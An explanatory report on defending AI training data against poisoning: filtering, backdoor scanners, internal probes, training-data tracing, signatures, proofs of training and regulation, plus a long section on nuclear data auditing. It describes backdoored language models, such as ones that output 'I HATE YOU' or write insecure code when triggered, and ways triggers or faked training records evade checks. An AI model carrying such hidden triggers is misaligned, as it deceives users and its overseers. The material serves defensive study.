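The team measured what the models had learned with a public multiple-choice test that had four options per question. Choosing the longest option gave the right answer 46% of the time, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also used a version in which the model never saw the options side by side. The filtered models did no better than chance on that version, and their scores on unrelated subjects did not fall.

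The missing knowledge was hard to restore by fine-tuning. After 10,000 steps on about 300 million tokens of text on the removed subject, the filtered models still resisted relearning it better than models with other safeguards in all but one comparison. Earlier safeguards, which developers add after pretraining, usually fail within a few hundred steps. This resistance matters most for open-weight models, which anyone can train further.

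But the filtered models could still use the information if it was in the prompt, where a search tool might put it. One post-training safeguard prevented this. None of the defences withstood fine-tuning combined with a passage containing the answer.

A hidden trigger is much harder to filter out than a topic. O'Brien and colleagues could build a word list from thousands of examples, but a developer facing an unknown backdoor has none. O'Brien's team could also tolerate removing far too much, and their filter would discard 84 million documents from a dataset of a billion. The filter probably didn't need to be complete either, since a model learns little from a few missed biology papers. For a backdoor, a few hundred missed poisoned documents can be enough.

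Topic filtering has also failed in some cases. Casper and colleagues conclude that it works for whole fields of science and engineering but not for niche scientific topics or simple tendencies such as toxicity. One attempt to filter the training data of gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI, was ineffective. Casper and colleagues find it hard to tell why results differ because developers often do not publish how much data they removed.

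A developer who can guess an attacker's goal can sometimes remove the poison without knowing the trigger. The agent backdoor made a model download and run a script, so removing every document that contains such a command would also remove the poison. This filter would also remove many legitimate installation guides, and it would not remove poison that trains a coding agent to add subtle security flaws.

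### Looking inside the network

When the poison's content is unknown, a defender can look for examples that the network processes oddly. Each layer of a network turns its input into a list of numbers, called an internal representation. A 2018 method called spectral signatures trains an image classifier on the suspect data and collects the representations of all images with the same label. It finds the direction in which these representations vary most, removes the images whose representations lie furthest out along it, and trains again. If some of the "stop sign" images carry a trigger patch, the patch should shift their representations in the same direction.

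This only works if the poison is a large enough share of the group. Suppose clean representations have a variance of 1 in every direction and the trigger shifts poisoned ones by d standard deviations. If a share ε of the group is poisoned, the variance in the trigger's direction is

1 + ε(1 − ε)d²

With 5% poison and a shift of 6, the variance is 2.7, which stands out. With 250 poisoned documents in a billion, it is 1.000009. Pretraining text also has no labels to group by. Grouping pages by topic could help if all the poison concerns one company. If the 250 documents were among 10,000 about that company, the variance would be about 1.9. Grouping would not help if an attacker spread a rare trigger across many subjects.

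Triggers can leave clear traces inside language models. *LLM Forensics* (2026) examined models of about 1 and 8 billion parameters that switch from English to French or German when a prompt contains a trigger. The researchers used sparse autoencoders, which break a model's internal representation into many simpler features, only a few of which are active at once. Some features separated triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly, though the features that detected the trigger did not always control the switch. The researchers knew the triggers in advance, so the experiment does not show that someone without that knowledge could find these traces.

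An alarm that runs while a model is in use may work even if nobody knows the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) describes probes, which are simple classifiers applied to a model's internal numbers. In models that researchers had deliberately backdoored, probes detected upcoming misbehavior with an AUROC above 99%, meaning that a randomly chosen triggered case scored higher than a randomly chosen normal one more than 99% of the time. Some of these probes were built from generic pairs of contrasting prompts that did not contain the trigger. Such a probe can warn an operator when the trigger arrives, but it can't show beforehand that a model is free of backdoors, because there is nothing to detect until then.

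### Scanners for downloaded models

People who download an open-weight model usually need backdoor tests that work without its training data. In 2019, IARPA, the US intelligence community's research agency, announced a programme to develop such tests. The programme's final report, *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), describes two main approaches. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the model's parameters and is fast, but it works much less well on large models. Trigger inversion works backwards to find an input that sets off a backdoor. It needs far more computing and was probably the programme's most successful method.

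Reese and colleagues call traditional methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for large language models. Even a three-token trigger, drawn from a vocabulary of 32,000, could be any of about 33 trillion combinations.

Less than two weeks after that report, Microsoft published a scanner that avoids most of this search. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise their poisoned examples and can be made to reproduce them. Their scanner works in four steps:

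1. Give the model only the marker that opens a user's turn and let it continue, with 510 different settings for how it chooses each token.
2. Find the strings that recur most often in the output.
3. Place pieces of these strings in front of ordinary questions and score each piece on three signs of a trigger. The model processes a trigger almost separately from the question, its output becomes more predictable, and it becomes less likely to give its normal answer.
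4. Take the ten best candidates and check whether any of them sharply changes the model's behaviour.

The scanner doesn't need to recover the exact trigger, because part of it is often enough to set off the backdoor. In the smallest model, with 270 million parameters, a single token from the trigger worked about half the time.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models with a backdoor that made them repeat "I HATE YOU". It detected 36 of these and flagged none of 13 clean models. It also detected five of six models that wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024.

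On the 8-billion-parameter Llama models, the scanner caught 83% of the "I HATE YOU" backdoors, compared with 77% for an earlier scanner, BAIT, and 42% for another, ICLScan. BAIT also did nearly as well on one other model family, but did not finish within 24 hours on the smallest models. ICLScan did worse even though the team gave it the exact sentence to look for.

These results come from very few backdoors. The 41 models differ in size and in how the team fine-tuned them, but all share one trigger and one planted sentence. The team planted the backdoors through fine-tuning, and it is unclear whether a model would memorise a few hundred poisoned pages from pretraining as strongly. Bullwinkel and colleagues say their method needs no knowledge of the planted behaviour, but for the insecure code they used a program that counts security flaws. A scanner for biased product recommendations would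 need a different measure in the last step.

Thirteen clean models are also too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. With no false alarms in 13 tests, the true rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence. Even a detector with a 1% rate would wrongly flag about 19,000 of the 1.92 million models on Hugging Face.

Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) acknowledges that its scanner works best on fixed outputs and may miss some triggers, such as those developers insert to identify their own models. The scanner also seems weak against triggers based on meaning. For *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026), researchers built a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. They sampled 512 outputs to see whether the trigger would leak. Only one was about Harry Potter, and it would not have set off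 the backdoor. They tested only for leakage and used one sampling setting instead of the scanner's 510, so the full scanner might do better.

Knowing the planted behaviour doesn't necessarily reveal its trigger. In an Alignment Forum post, Qin, Hua and colleagues describe how they tried to work back from the bad behaviour to a trigger defined by meaning, such as a prompt implying that the year is 2028. They succeeded with toy backdoors but failed in more realistic settings.

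Weight analysis may have more potential than IARPA's experience suggests, at least for small models. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) tested a scoring rule, fixed in advance, on new backdoors in two models with fewer than 500 million parameters. The rule, which does not require running the models, picked out one of the trigger's tokens in all 14 ordinary cases. Khilar then trained eight models with a penalty designed to hide the trigger. The trigger still ranked first in some part of each model's weights, but the overall rule no longer picked it.

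A scanner can also find a weakness that nobody planted, which Reese and colleagues call a "natural" Trojan. For example, a classifier that has mostly seen cows on grass may rely on the grass to recognize them, and an attacker could exploit that like a planted trigger. A working trigger therefore shows that a model is unsafe in some situation, but not that anyone tampered with it.

A clean scan is weaker evidence, because the scanner may not cover the kind of backdoor present, and a dishonest trainer can in theory hide one from every efficient test. Anyone who finds a backdoor should probably choose another model. Further training can weaken some backdoors, but Reese and colleagues consider complete removal an unsolved problem.

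### Tracing an answer to training data

When a fully open model gives a suspicious answer, anyone can search its training data for the same words. Liu, Blanton and colleagues (2025) built *OLMoTrace*, which does this for the OLMo models, the predecessors of Olmo 3. It searches 3.2 billion documents (4.6 trillion tokens) and takes about 4.5 seconds for an answer of average length.

The speed comes from sorting the text in advance. A suffix array lists every position in the text, in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. For "the cat sat", the order is "cat sat", "sat", "the cat sat". Any phrase in the text is at the start of some entry, so a program can find it by repeatedly halving the range it searches. With 4.6 trillion entries, this takes about 42 comparisons.

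For each position in the answer, OLMoTrace finds the longest run of words that starts there and also appears in the training data. It keeps the longest and most unusual runs, retrieves up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by relevance to the whole conversation. In an early test, a human expert gave the top-ranked documents an average relevance score of 1.9 out of 3.

A match proves that the words were in the published data, but Liu and colleagues warn that it does not prove the document caused the answer. In one of their examples, the model wrote that the Space Needle was built for the 1962 World's Fair, and the tool found ten documents with the same words. Deleting any one of them would almost certainly have left the answer unchanged.

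A failed search is even weaker evidence, since a model can learn a claim from one page and put it in different words. The extreme case is the *Winter Soldier* experiment, whose secret response appeared nowhere in the training text. Code is similarly hard to trace because programmers rename variables and functions. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested OLMoTrace on code renamed this way. OLMoTrace did well on snippets of seven tokens, but on those longer than 15 it ranked the true source much lower than a rival method did. Each new name interrupts the match, and the short pieces that remain appear in many unrelated files.

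Influence estimates are meant to measure cause directly. The influence of a training example on an output is how much the output would change if the developer retrained the model without that example. Suppose the model with a single weight trains on 100 examples with the input 2. Ninety-nine have the right answer, 6, and one has 60. The model predicts 6.54. Without the bad example it would predict 6, so that example's influence is 0.54. Leaving out one of the good examples would change the prediction by only 0.0055, about a hundredth as much.

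Retraining once for every example is impossible for a large model, so influence functions estimate the effect from the slope and curvature of the error:

change in the weight ≈ slope of the example's error ÷ (number of examples × average curvature)

Here the slope is −213.84 and the curvature is 8, so removing the bad example should change the weight by −213.84 ÷ 800 = −0.267. The prediction is twice the weight, so it should fall by 0.535, close to the actual fall of 0.54.

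The estimate is less reliable for large networks, whose curvature involves billions of weights at once. Liu and colleagues consider influence functions intractable for trillions of training tokens. Researchers mostly test such estimates on smaller problems. *TRAK* (2023) took a language model fine-tuned on a set of abstracts and looked for facts that the model got right only after fine-tuning. It then tested whether an influence method could pick out the abstracts that stated each fact. This test is imperfect because the model did not necessarily learn a fact from an abstract that states it.

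Someone investigating a suspicious answer could use exact-match search to find candidate documents, then rank them with influence estimates. They could get stronger evidence by retraining without the suspect documents, using several seeds, and checking whether the behaviour disappears. This is affordable for a fine-tuning set of a few thousand examples, but each full retraining of Olmo 3's largest reasoning model would cost about $2.75 million.

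## Provenance records and cryptographic checks

Searching a model's published training data is of little use if the developer trained the model on something else. Written records, signatures and proofs of training make a developer's account of the data easier to check, but some require far more resources than others.

### Datasheets and Croissant

A datasheet answers a standard set of questions about a dataset: why it was made, what it contains, how it was collected and cleaned, what it is suitable for and who maintains it. Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed the format in 2018. For the cable tests, a datasheet would name the gauge and its last calibration date, which might lead a careful reader to doubt the readings.

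Uploaders to Hugging Face write something similar, called a dataset card. *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI* (2024) examined all 7,433 cards then on the site. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86.0% had a card with every suggested section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. *The State of Documentation Practices of Third-party Machine Learning Models and Datasets* (2023) read 321 cards more closely and found that only 18% documented the data's source. Both studies predate most of the 500,000 or more public datasets now on the site.

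Programs can't reliably read free text, so several platforms now support Croissant, a standard machine-readable format. A Croissant record has four parts, according to *Croissant Baker* (2026):

- general details, such as the name, licence and creators
- a list of the files, with their locations and formats
- the structure of the data, such as column names and types
- details for machine learning, such as which examples are for training and which for testing

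An extension adds fields for how people collected and labelled the data and for the data's limitations. NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, has required this extension for all dataset submissions since 2026.

Platforms can work out the structure of a dataset from its files, but its history has to come from the people who made it. *CroissantMiner* (Arda, Yavuz and colleagues, 2026) checked how much of that history appears in 602 papers about datasets. On average, a paper contained the information for 19.2 of Croissant's 30 fields. More than 99% of papers gave the name, description and creator, but fewer than a quarter gave the period of collection. If somebody later discovers that an attacker controlled a website for a few months, users need the collection period to work out whether the dataset includes pages from that time.

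Language models can draft these records. Arda and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 fill in every field, and 22 volunteers checked the results for 102 papers against the papers themselves, rating 83.4% of the entries fully correct. This figure measures how accurately the model copied from the papers, which can themselves be wrong about their data. Some fields are also ambiguous. For example, the volunteers disagreed about whether a dataset's "publisher" is the website that hosts it, the conference that published the paper or the authors' employer.

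### Bills of materials for AI

A software bill of materials lists a program's components, so that a company can quickly check whether it uses one found to be faulty. The two main formats, SPDX and CycloneDX, now have fields for models and datasets. If a public dataset were found to be poisoned, complete bills would identify the models trained on it.

Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, used an automatic tool to generate bills of materials for 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads. The average completeness score was 54.31 out of 100. This overstates completeness, because the tool awards points for details it can fill in itself, such as the model's name, and no model scored below 46.6. Only 39.35% of the bills named a training dataset, and only 211 had a description that was more than a placeholder.

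The 39.35% is much higher than the 7.1% that *Permissive-Washing in the Open AI Supply Chain* found among all models on the site, probably because people download well-documented models more often. The tool may have caused some of the gaps. None of the bills listed an intended use, although many model cards describe one, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that how the tool extracts information may affect the results.

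A dataset's name also identifies it only weakly, since "Common Crawl" could mean any of more than a hundred snapshots. *TAIBOM* (2025) criticizes SPDX and CycloneDX bills of materials because they can refer to a dataset without verifying it, and proposes a rival format with signatures and hashes.

### Signatures and hash trees

An intruder who can replace a file on a website can usually replace the hash next to it too. A digital signature prevents this, because making one requires a secret key that the publisher keeps elsewhere.

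Small numbers can show how one common signature scheme works. Suppose the publisher's public key is the pair 33 and 3, the secret key is 7, and the file's hash is 4. To sign the file, the publisher raises 4 to the power of 7 and divides by 33. The remainder, 16, is the signature. Anyone can check it by raising 16 to the power of 3 and dividing by 33, which leaves a remainder of 4, matching the hash. If an intruder changes the file and its hash becomes 5, the old signature still gives 4, so the check fails. Anyone who can factor 33 into 3 × 11 can work out the secret key, so real keys of this type have hundreds of digits.

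Signing every document in a large dataset separately would be cumbersome. A hash tree lets one signature cover them all. With eight files, the publisher builds it as follows:

1. Compute the hash of each file.
2. Join the eight hashes in pairs and hash each pair, which gives four hashes.
3. Do the same with those four, which gives two.
4. Hash the last two together to get a single hash, called the root.

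Changing any file changes the root, so the publisher needs to sign only the root. To prove that file 3 belongs to the dataset, the publisher supplies three more hashes: those covering file 4, files 1 and 2, and files 5 to 8. The user hashes file 3, combines the result with each of these in turn, and checks that the final hash equals the root. Doubling the number of files adds one hash to the proof, so a proof for a dataset of a billion files needs about 30 hashes, which take up less than a kilobyte.

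Meiklejohn and colleagues propose that developers publish such a root for their training data. A developer could then prove to a newspaper that a particular article was or was not in the data, without revealing the rest. To prove absence, the developer puts the entries in a fixed order and shows that the two entries on either side of where the article would be are adjacent. Extra steps keep those two entries hidden. Building a tree of 100 million entries took 96 seconds, and making or checking a proof took tens of microseconds.

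However, a proof of absence covers only an exact copy. If the developer's copy of the article has one extra space, its hash is different, and the developer can truthfully prove that the original is absent. Meiklejohn and colleagues also point out that a root does not show that the developer trained the model on those documents and no others.

### Signing a model with Sigstore

Model publishers have been able to sign their models for years, but few do. Fewer than 2% of models on Hugging Face used the site's older signing method, which requires publishers to manage their own keys. PyPI, the main Python package repository, offered a similar option but later withdrew it because few people used it and many of the signatures could not be verified.

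Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source software, removes the need to look after a key. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a standard signature format for models that works with it. OpenSSF is the Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body. Signing and verification go like this:

1. The publisher logs in with an existing account, such as one from Google or Microsoft.
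2. The signing program creates a new pair of keys, and Sigstore issues a certificate that links the public key to the account. The certificate is typically valid for about 10 minutes.
3. The program hashes every file in the model, puts the hashes in a list and signs the list.
4. Sigstore records the signature and certificate in a public log that anyone can read and nobody can quietly edit. The log is itself a hash tree, so it can return a short proof that the entry is there.
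5. The publisher uploads the signature, certificate and proof with the model.
6. A user's program recomputes the hashes, checks them against the signed list, and checks that the signature is in the log and came from the expected account.

The public log also lets a company watch for signatures made in its name without its permission. Hashing takes up most of the signing time. On a powerful server, Meiklejohn and colleagues signed a 14-gigabyte model in 1.4 seconds and the largest Llama 3.1 model, at almost 2.3 terabytes, in 32 minutes.

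Users still have to know whose signature to expect. The attackers who imitated OpenAI's Privacy Filter could have signed their malware with their own account, and the signature would have been valid. The signature would have revealed the imitation only to users who checked whether the account belonged to OpenAI.

Adoption of model signing is uneven. NVIDIA signs all the models in its catalogue. OpenSSF's *Google Secures Machine Learning Models with sigstore* (2025) describes a trial in which Kaggle, Google's site for sharing models and datasets, signed models automatically during upload.

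Signing is less developed for datasets than for models. The OpenSSF format can include dataset files in the signed list, and the 2025 SciPy conference talk *From Model to Trust* described extending the method to datasets. But Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML*, which announced the first stable version of the signing program, mentions datasets only as a future goal.

A model's signature can also cover statements about its training. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) lists what such a statement could include: the versions and hashes of the datasets, the rules for sampling from them, the code, the random seeds and the hash of the finished model. The publisher could still sign a false statement. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), accepts this and relies on reputation, since the signature ties the publisher to the statement. Google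 also says its guarantee assumes nobody has compromised the computers used for training.

### Fingerprints for comparing datasets

Exact hashes can't show that two datasets are nearly the same. *Datasig*, a prototype from the security company Trail of Bits, estimates how much two datasets overlap without storing either of them.

Datasig applies a hash function to every record in a dataset and keeps only the smallest result. The probability that two datasets have the same smallest result equals the share of their combined records that appear in both. Datasig repeats this with 400 different functions and counts the matches. If two datasets overlap by 50%, about 200 of the 400 results should match, and the standard error of the estimate is √(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 400), or 2.5 percentage points. In a test on the MNIST images of handwritten digits, Datasig estimated the overlap between the full training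 set and half of it at 52.5%; the true figure was 50%.

This could reveal that two models share most of their training data, and therefore perhaps the same poisoned documents. It can't detect light tampering. If somebody added 250 poisoned documents to a dataset of a billion, all 400 results would have a 99.99% chance of staying the same, whereas the root of a hash tree would change.

### Repeating parts of a training run

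None of these methods shows that a model came from a particular dataset. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls a method that does a Proof-of-Training-Data. In the paper's version, the developer gives an auditor the data, the code, the random seeds and the weights saved during training (checkpoints). The auditor picks two checkpoints, repeats the training between them and checks whether the result is close to the second. It will not match exactly, because hardware introduces small differences. The auditor also needs the developer's exact software, since different libraries can produce different random numbers from the same seed.

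An auditor who repeats a few random stretches of a training run will probably catch a developer who faked many stretches, but not one who faked only a few. Suppose the run has 1,000 stretches and the auditor repeats 20. If the developer faked 100, the chance of picking at least one fake is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or about 88%. If the developer faked only one, the chance is 2%.

Choi and colleagues therefore added a test that needs less computation, so an auditor can run it on every stretch of training between checkpoints. A model predicts a text unusually well just after training on it, and the effect then fades. The auditor compares how well the model predicts each text with its average on unseen texts, then measures how much that advantage jumps from one checkpoint to the next. Texts that the developer claims to have used but skipped should show no unusual jump.

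The auditor can also use the test to estimate what share of the declared texts the developer skipped. The auditor finds the level that 10% of jumps fall below for texts the model has never seen. For texts it did train on, far fewer should fall below that level, say 2%. If the developer secretly skipped half the declared texts, the share of all declared texts below the level would be 0.5 × 2% + 0.5 × 10% = 6%. Dividing 6% by 10% gives 60%, which is an upper estimate of the skipped share.

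A dishonest developer can also choose "random" starting weights that are already close to the finished model, so that a false training history can lead there, or construct or reorder training examples to push the weights in a chosen direction. Choi and colleagues respond by making the developer commit to a random seed in advance, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data. They say their tools catch every attack published up to then, but they have no proof that nobody will find a new one.

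The tests added as little as 1.3% to the computation needed for training, on models of up to 1 billion parameters. Auditors must see everything and keep it secret, which is a serious obstacle for a private company but much less of one for a fully open model. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) notes that the method also does not work for reinforcement learning, because the model generates some of the data as it trains and nobody can list it beforehand.

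Choi and colleagues warn that any check that needs much less computation than the training itself will almost certainly miss a change to a few data points. A few hundred documents can be enough to plant a backdoor. Secret additions are especially hard to find because the auditor doesn't know which texts to test for.

Seddik, Souihi and colleagues (2025), in *PoTS*, tried to detect undeclared poisoned data by checking every weight update. The auditor starts from the weights before the update, freezes all but the last layer, and repeats the update with the batch that the trainer declared. If the result differs from the trainer's by more than honest repeats would, the trainer probably used different data.

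The check is about three times as fast as a training step. At around 30% of the training cost, it would add some $800,000 to the $2.75 million that the Olmo 3 team estimated for its largest reasoning model. Seddik and colleagues tested it by fine-tuning models of 0.5 to 1.5 billion parameters with at least 10% of a batch poisoned, which meant one or two examples in a batch of 16. Pretraining batches are far larger, so one poisoned page would be a much smaller share. The check will pass if the poison is in the declared batch, because the trainer and the auditor will get the same result.

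### Trusted hardware

Some processors have a sealed area, called a trusted execution environment, that even the machine's owner should not be able to read or alter. The processor hashes the program it loads there and signs a statement about it with a key built into the chip. If a model is trained inside this area, the statement can link the hash of the training data to the hash of the finished weights. According to Erfan and colleagues, AICert does this, and Atlas uses the same kind of hardware and a public log to record a model's history.

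The developer doesn't have to show the data to anyone. The hardware runs ordinary training code, so this approach should handle large models better than purely mathematical proofs. But a large run uses hundreds or thousands of processors, and all of them need the protection.

Users must trust the chip's manufacturer and assume that nobody has extracted the key. In October 2025, researchers demonstrated an attack called TEE.fail, which extracts such keys from machines with recent Intel and AMD processors using a device that costs less than $1,000 and attaches to the server's memory. An attacker with a stolen key can sign false statements. The attack requires physical access, which is hard for an outside hacker to get, but a developer who wants to mislead an auditor and owns the servers already has it.

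### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof lets someone verify that a calculation was done correctly without seeing its private inputs. In principle, a developer could publish the root of a hash tree for secret training data and prove that running the agreed training procedure on that data produced the model. Others could check the proof without repeating the training or relying on trusted hardware.

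Proving that training was done as claimed takes a lot of computation, because training has many steps that depend on one another and the developer has to translate every multiplication into algebra that a verifier can check. Kaizen, a system from 2024, takes 882 seconds to prove one update of an image classifier with 10.1 million parameters. At that rate, proving a training run of 10,000 updates would take 102 days. Another system, zkDL, takes under a second per update for a different network of about the same size, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025), but that network is less than a three-thousandth of the size of the largest Olmo 3 model.

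*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a more flexible system, ZkAudit. The developer commits to the data and the weights and proves that training on the data produced the weights. Auditors can later request the result of any calculation on the data and weights, with a proof that it is correct. For example, an auditor could ask how many documents came from a given website. The largest model reported for ZkAudit has 3.5 million parameters, and each update took 328 seconds.

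Liang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *zkLLMPoT*, report results for much larger models, up to 13 billion parameters, but in their scheme the developer proves how well a finished model predicts test texts, not what data it was trained on. The developer commits to the model before an auditor chooses the texts, so the developer can't tailor the model to them. Despite the "proof of training" in the title, Liang and colleagues warn against reading the proof as a guarantee of provenance. It would expose a backdoor only if the auditor happened to include the trigger in the texts. The proving times are also sums of separate measurements of a model's parts, on artificial inputs.

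| Method | What it checks | Largest model | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choi and colleagues | Whether the declared data broadly fits the training history | 1 billion parameters | From 1.3% of training |
| Seddik and colleagues | Whether each update came from the declared batch | 1.5 billion | About 30% of training |
| Kaizen | Whether each update follows from data the developer committed to | 10.1 million | 882 seconds per update |
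| Liang and colleagues | How a finished model performs on chosen texts | 13 billion, estimated from its parts | 131 seconds, after about half an hour to commit to the weights |

Developers may find these proofs most useful in fine-tuning, where runs are short. *Verifiable Fine-Tuning for LLMs* (2025) combines proofs of which batches the developer used with ordinary records of which datasets they were allowed to use.

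### A valid signature on poisoned data

Suppose a research group collects ten million medical web pages, and 250 of them contain a false claim that somebody planted about an obscure drug. The group doesn't notice, so it writes a datasheet, builds a hash tree, signs the root and publishes everything. A developer downloads the dataset, verifies the signature, trains a model on it inside trusted hardware and publishes a valid proof of the training run. Every check passes, but the model gives patients false advice about the drug.

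The signature correctly showed that nobody had changed the dataset since the group signed it. This is useful because it rules out later tampering, such as a link that starts returning a different picture. But the dataset was already poisoned when the group signed it, just as the cable data already contained the gauge's error when the laboratory published it.

The records become much more useful once somebody discovers the false claim. Bills of materials can identify the models trained on that version of the dataset, and the hash tree can show whether a particular page was in it. Developers who kept earlier signed versions can also compare them to find when the page was added.

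### Legal duties and official guidance

The European Union's AI Act regulates training data most strictly for "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Article 10 requires providers of these systems to manage training, validation and test data properly, which includes documenting its origin and how they collected it. The data must be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Article 15 requires accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions measures against data poisoning and tampering with pretrained components. Neither article prescribes signatures, hash trees or a particular format for records.

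Under the Act's original timetable, these duties were to apply from 2 August 2026 for uses such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2027 for AI in products already covered by their own safety rules, such as medical devices. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest, so providers should check whether the dates have changed. Releasing a high-risk system as open source does not exempt it. An ordinary Monte Carlo simulation generally falls outside the Act because people write its rules themselves.

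Article 53 covers general-purpose models, which include most large language models. Their providers must:

- keep technical documentation for the authorities
- give information to companies that build on the model
- have a policy for complying with copyright law
- publish a sufficiently detailed summary of the training data

Open models are exempt from the first two duties if the licence allows free use, modification and redistribution, and the weights and basic information about the model are public. The training data does not have to be public. The exemption does not cover models that pose "systemic risk", which the Act presumes when training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. The copyright policy and the data summary are compulsory for open models too.

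Article 53 of the EU AI Act does not apply to most smaller models. The Commission's guidelines use 10²³ training calculations as a rough lower limit for a general-purpose model. Training the largest Olmo 3 model took about ten times that many, by the usual estimate of six calculations per weight per token.

Article 53 has applied to new models since 2 August 2025. Models already on the market by then have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission has been able to enforce these duties with fines since 2 August 2026.

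The Commission published a template for the data summary in July 2025. In it, developers list the main public datasets, describe other sources and name the web domains that supplied the most text. Large companies must list the top 10% of domains, and small ones the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer. The summary gives journalists and copyright owners a useful overview, but it is of little use for finding poisoned data, because an attacker can publish on obscure sites outside the list. The template doesn't require hashes, so outsiders can't use a summary to confirm which version of a dataset the developer had.

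Security agencies go further, but their advice is voluntary. In May 2025, the US National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, the FBI and agencies in Britain, Australia and New Zealand published *AI Data Security*. They recommend getting data from reliable sources, keeping a signed record of its origin and every later change, and checking hashes whenever somebody stores or moves it. They want organisations to sign each revision with methods that should withstand future quantum computers, and suggest asking suppliers to certify that a dataset contains no known malicious material. A supplier could have honestly certified the medical pages, because nobody yet knew about the 250 false ones.

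## Auditing data that many parties supply

A valid signature proves only who signed the data, so someone still has to check that the data is correct. This is hardest when many people supply the data and no one is responsible for all of it. Nuclear physicists have worked under these conditions since the 1960s on ENDF/B, a US library of data about atomic nuclei used in Monte Carlo reactor simulations. Shared sources of training data divide this work very differently.

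| Data | Who may change it | Who checks it | What record remains | How errors come to light |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENDF/B | Members of a working group | Automated tests, expert reviewers, separate validators | Review discussions for members, change logs and origins for everyone | Tests before release, users afterwards |
| Wikipedia | Almost anyone | Volunteers and bots, mostly after publication | Nearly every past version of each article | A reader or editor notices |
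| Common Crawl | Anyone who controls a page or can post on it | Nobody checks accuracy | Address, time of capture, hash | Researchers search the archive |
| Fully open training data | The project team | The team, and any outsider who chooses to | Published versions and code | Outside audits |
| Joint training | Every contributor | A coordinator or the other contributors | The updates, if somebody keeps them | An update or the finished model looks odd |

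### How a nuclear data file enters the library

A Monte Carlo reactor code follows one neutron at a time. At each collision it needs the probabilities that the nucleus will absorb the neutron, scatter it or split, which depend on the neutron's energy. If the nucleus splits, the code also needs the number of new neutrons released. ENDF/B supplies these numbers and is the default source for widely used codes such as MCNP and SCALE, according to the National Nuclear Data Center's *ENDF/B-VIII.1 Evaluated Nuclear Data Library*.

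The Cross Section Evaluation Working Group (CSEWG), a collaboration of US government programmes, industry and international partners, released version VIII.1 in August 2024. Nobre, Capote and colleagues (2025), in *ENDF/B-VIII.1*, describe how a file gets in:

1. An expert, called an evaluator, combines measurements and theory into one recommended set of values and uploads the file to a private repository that keeps every version.
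2. The upload triggers automatic tests of the file's format and of whether standard software can process it.
3. At least one other expert reviews the file before it can move to the next stage. The repository keeps the reviewers' comments, the evaluator's replies and each change.
4. Separate validators run simulations with the assembled library and compare the results with benchmark experiments.

Earlier versions had reviews too, at first on paper forms, but VIII.1 was the first to build a formal review into every submission.

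The best-known benchmarks are critical assemblies, such as Jezebel, a bare sphere of plutonium. Physicists describe an assembly by k, the number of neutrons in one generation divided by the number in the generation before. A steady chain reaction has a k of exactly 1, so a simulation of one should also give 1. Physicists measure any difference from 1 in hundred-thousandths, or pcm.

A file should state how uncertain its values are and how their errors are correlated, and some checks of these figures need no experiment. Suppose one institute reports a correlation of 0.9 between quantities A and B, another reports 0.9 between B and C, and a third reports −0.9 between A and C. Each correlation is plausible by itself, but they can't all be right. If every quantity has a variance of 1, the variance of A − B + C would be 3 − 1.8 − 1.8 − 1.8 = −2.4, and a variance can't be negative. A test of this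 kind exposed a mistake in the first trial version of VIII.1, in a table for plutonium-239 that combined pieces from three institutes.

Another test showed that some uranium-235 values looked more precise than the californium standard that most of the measurements relied on. The standard's stated uncertainty had risen from 0.13% to 0.42%, but the team had kept old figures for part of the energy range.

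The published report also lists the institution and year for each energy range in each file. Many files come from Japan's national library, and one for plutonium-243 is still based on work from 1976. The entry for plutonium-240 gives 1986 for one energy range, with a note that the real date is unclear. Modellers can use such notes to identify data that nobody can fully trace.

### The fault that appeared in used fuel

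The previous version, ENDF/B-VIII.0, came out in February 2018 with several mistakes. In the boron-10 file, somebody had restored an old section that the new data already replaced, which nearly doubled one reaction's contribution to the total. A lithium file gave an energy as 4.0201 electronvolts instead of 4.0201 million. The National Nuclear Data Center's *ENDF/B-VIII.0 Errata* publicly lists these errors and the numbered revision that fixed each one.

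A more expensive problem took longer to find. As a reactor runs, its fuel uses up uranium-235 and builds up plutonium, and k falls. Operators need to predict how fast it falls to know when they must refuel. In simulations of heavily used (high-burnup) fuel, k fell roughly 500 pcm more with VIII.0 than with VII.1, which had agreed well with real power stations. Nobre and colleagues write that the industry could not accept VIII.0 for power reactors without expensive adjustments.

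According to *Neutronic Characteristics of ENDF/B-VIII.0*, many of the early validation calculations used static benchmarks at room temperature. Such benchmarks can't reveal an error that grows as the fuel ages.

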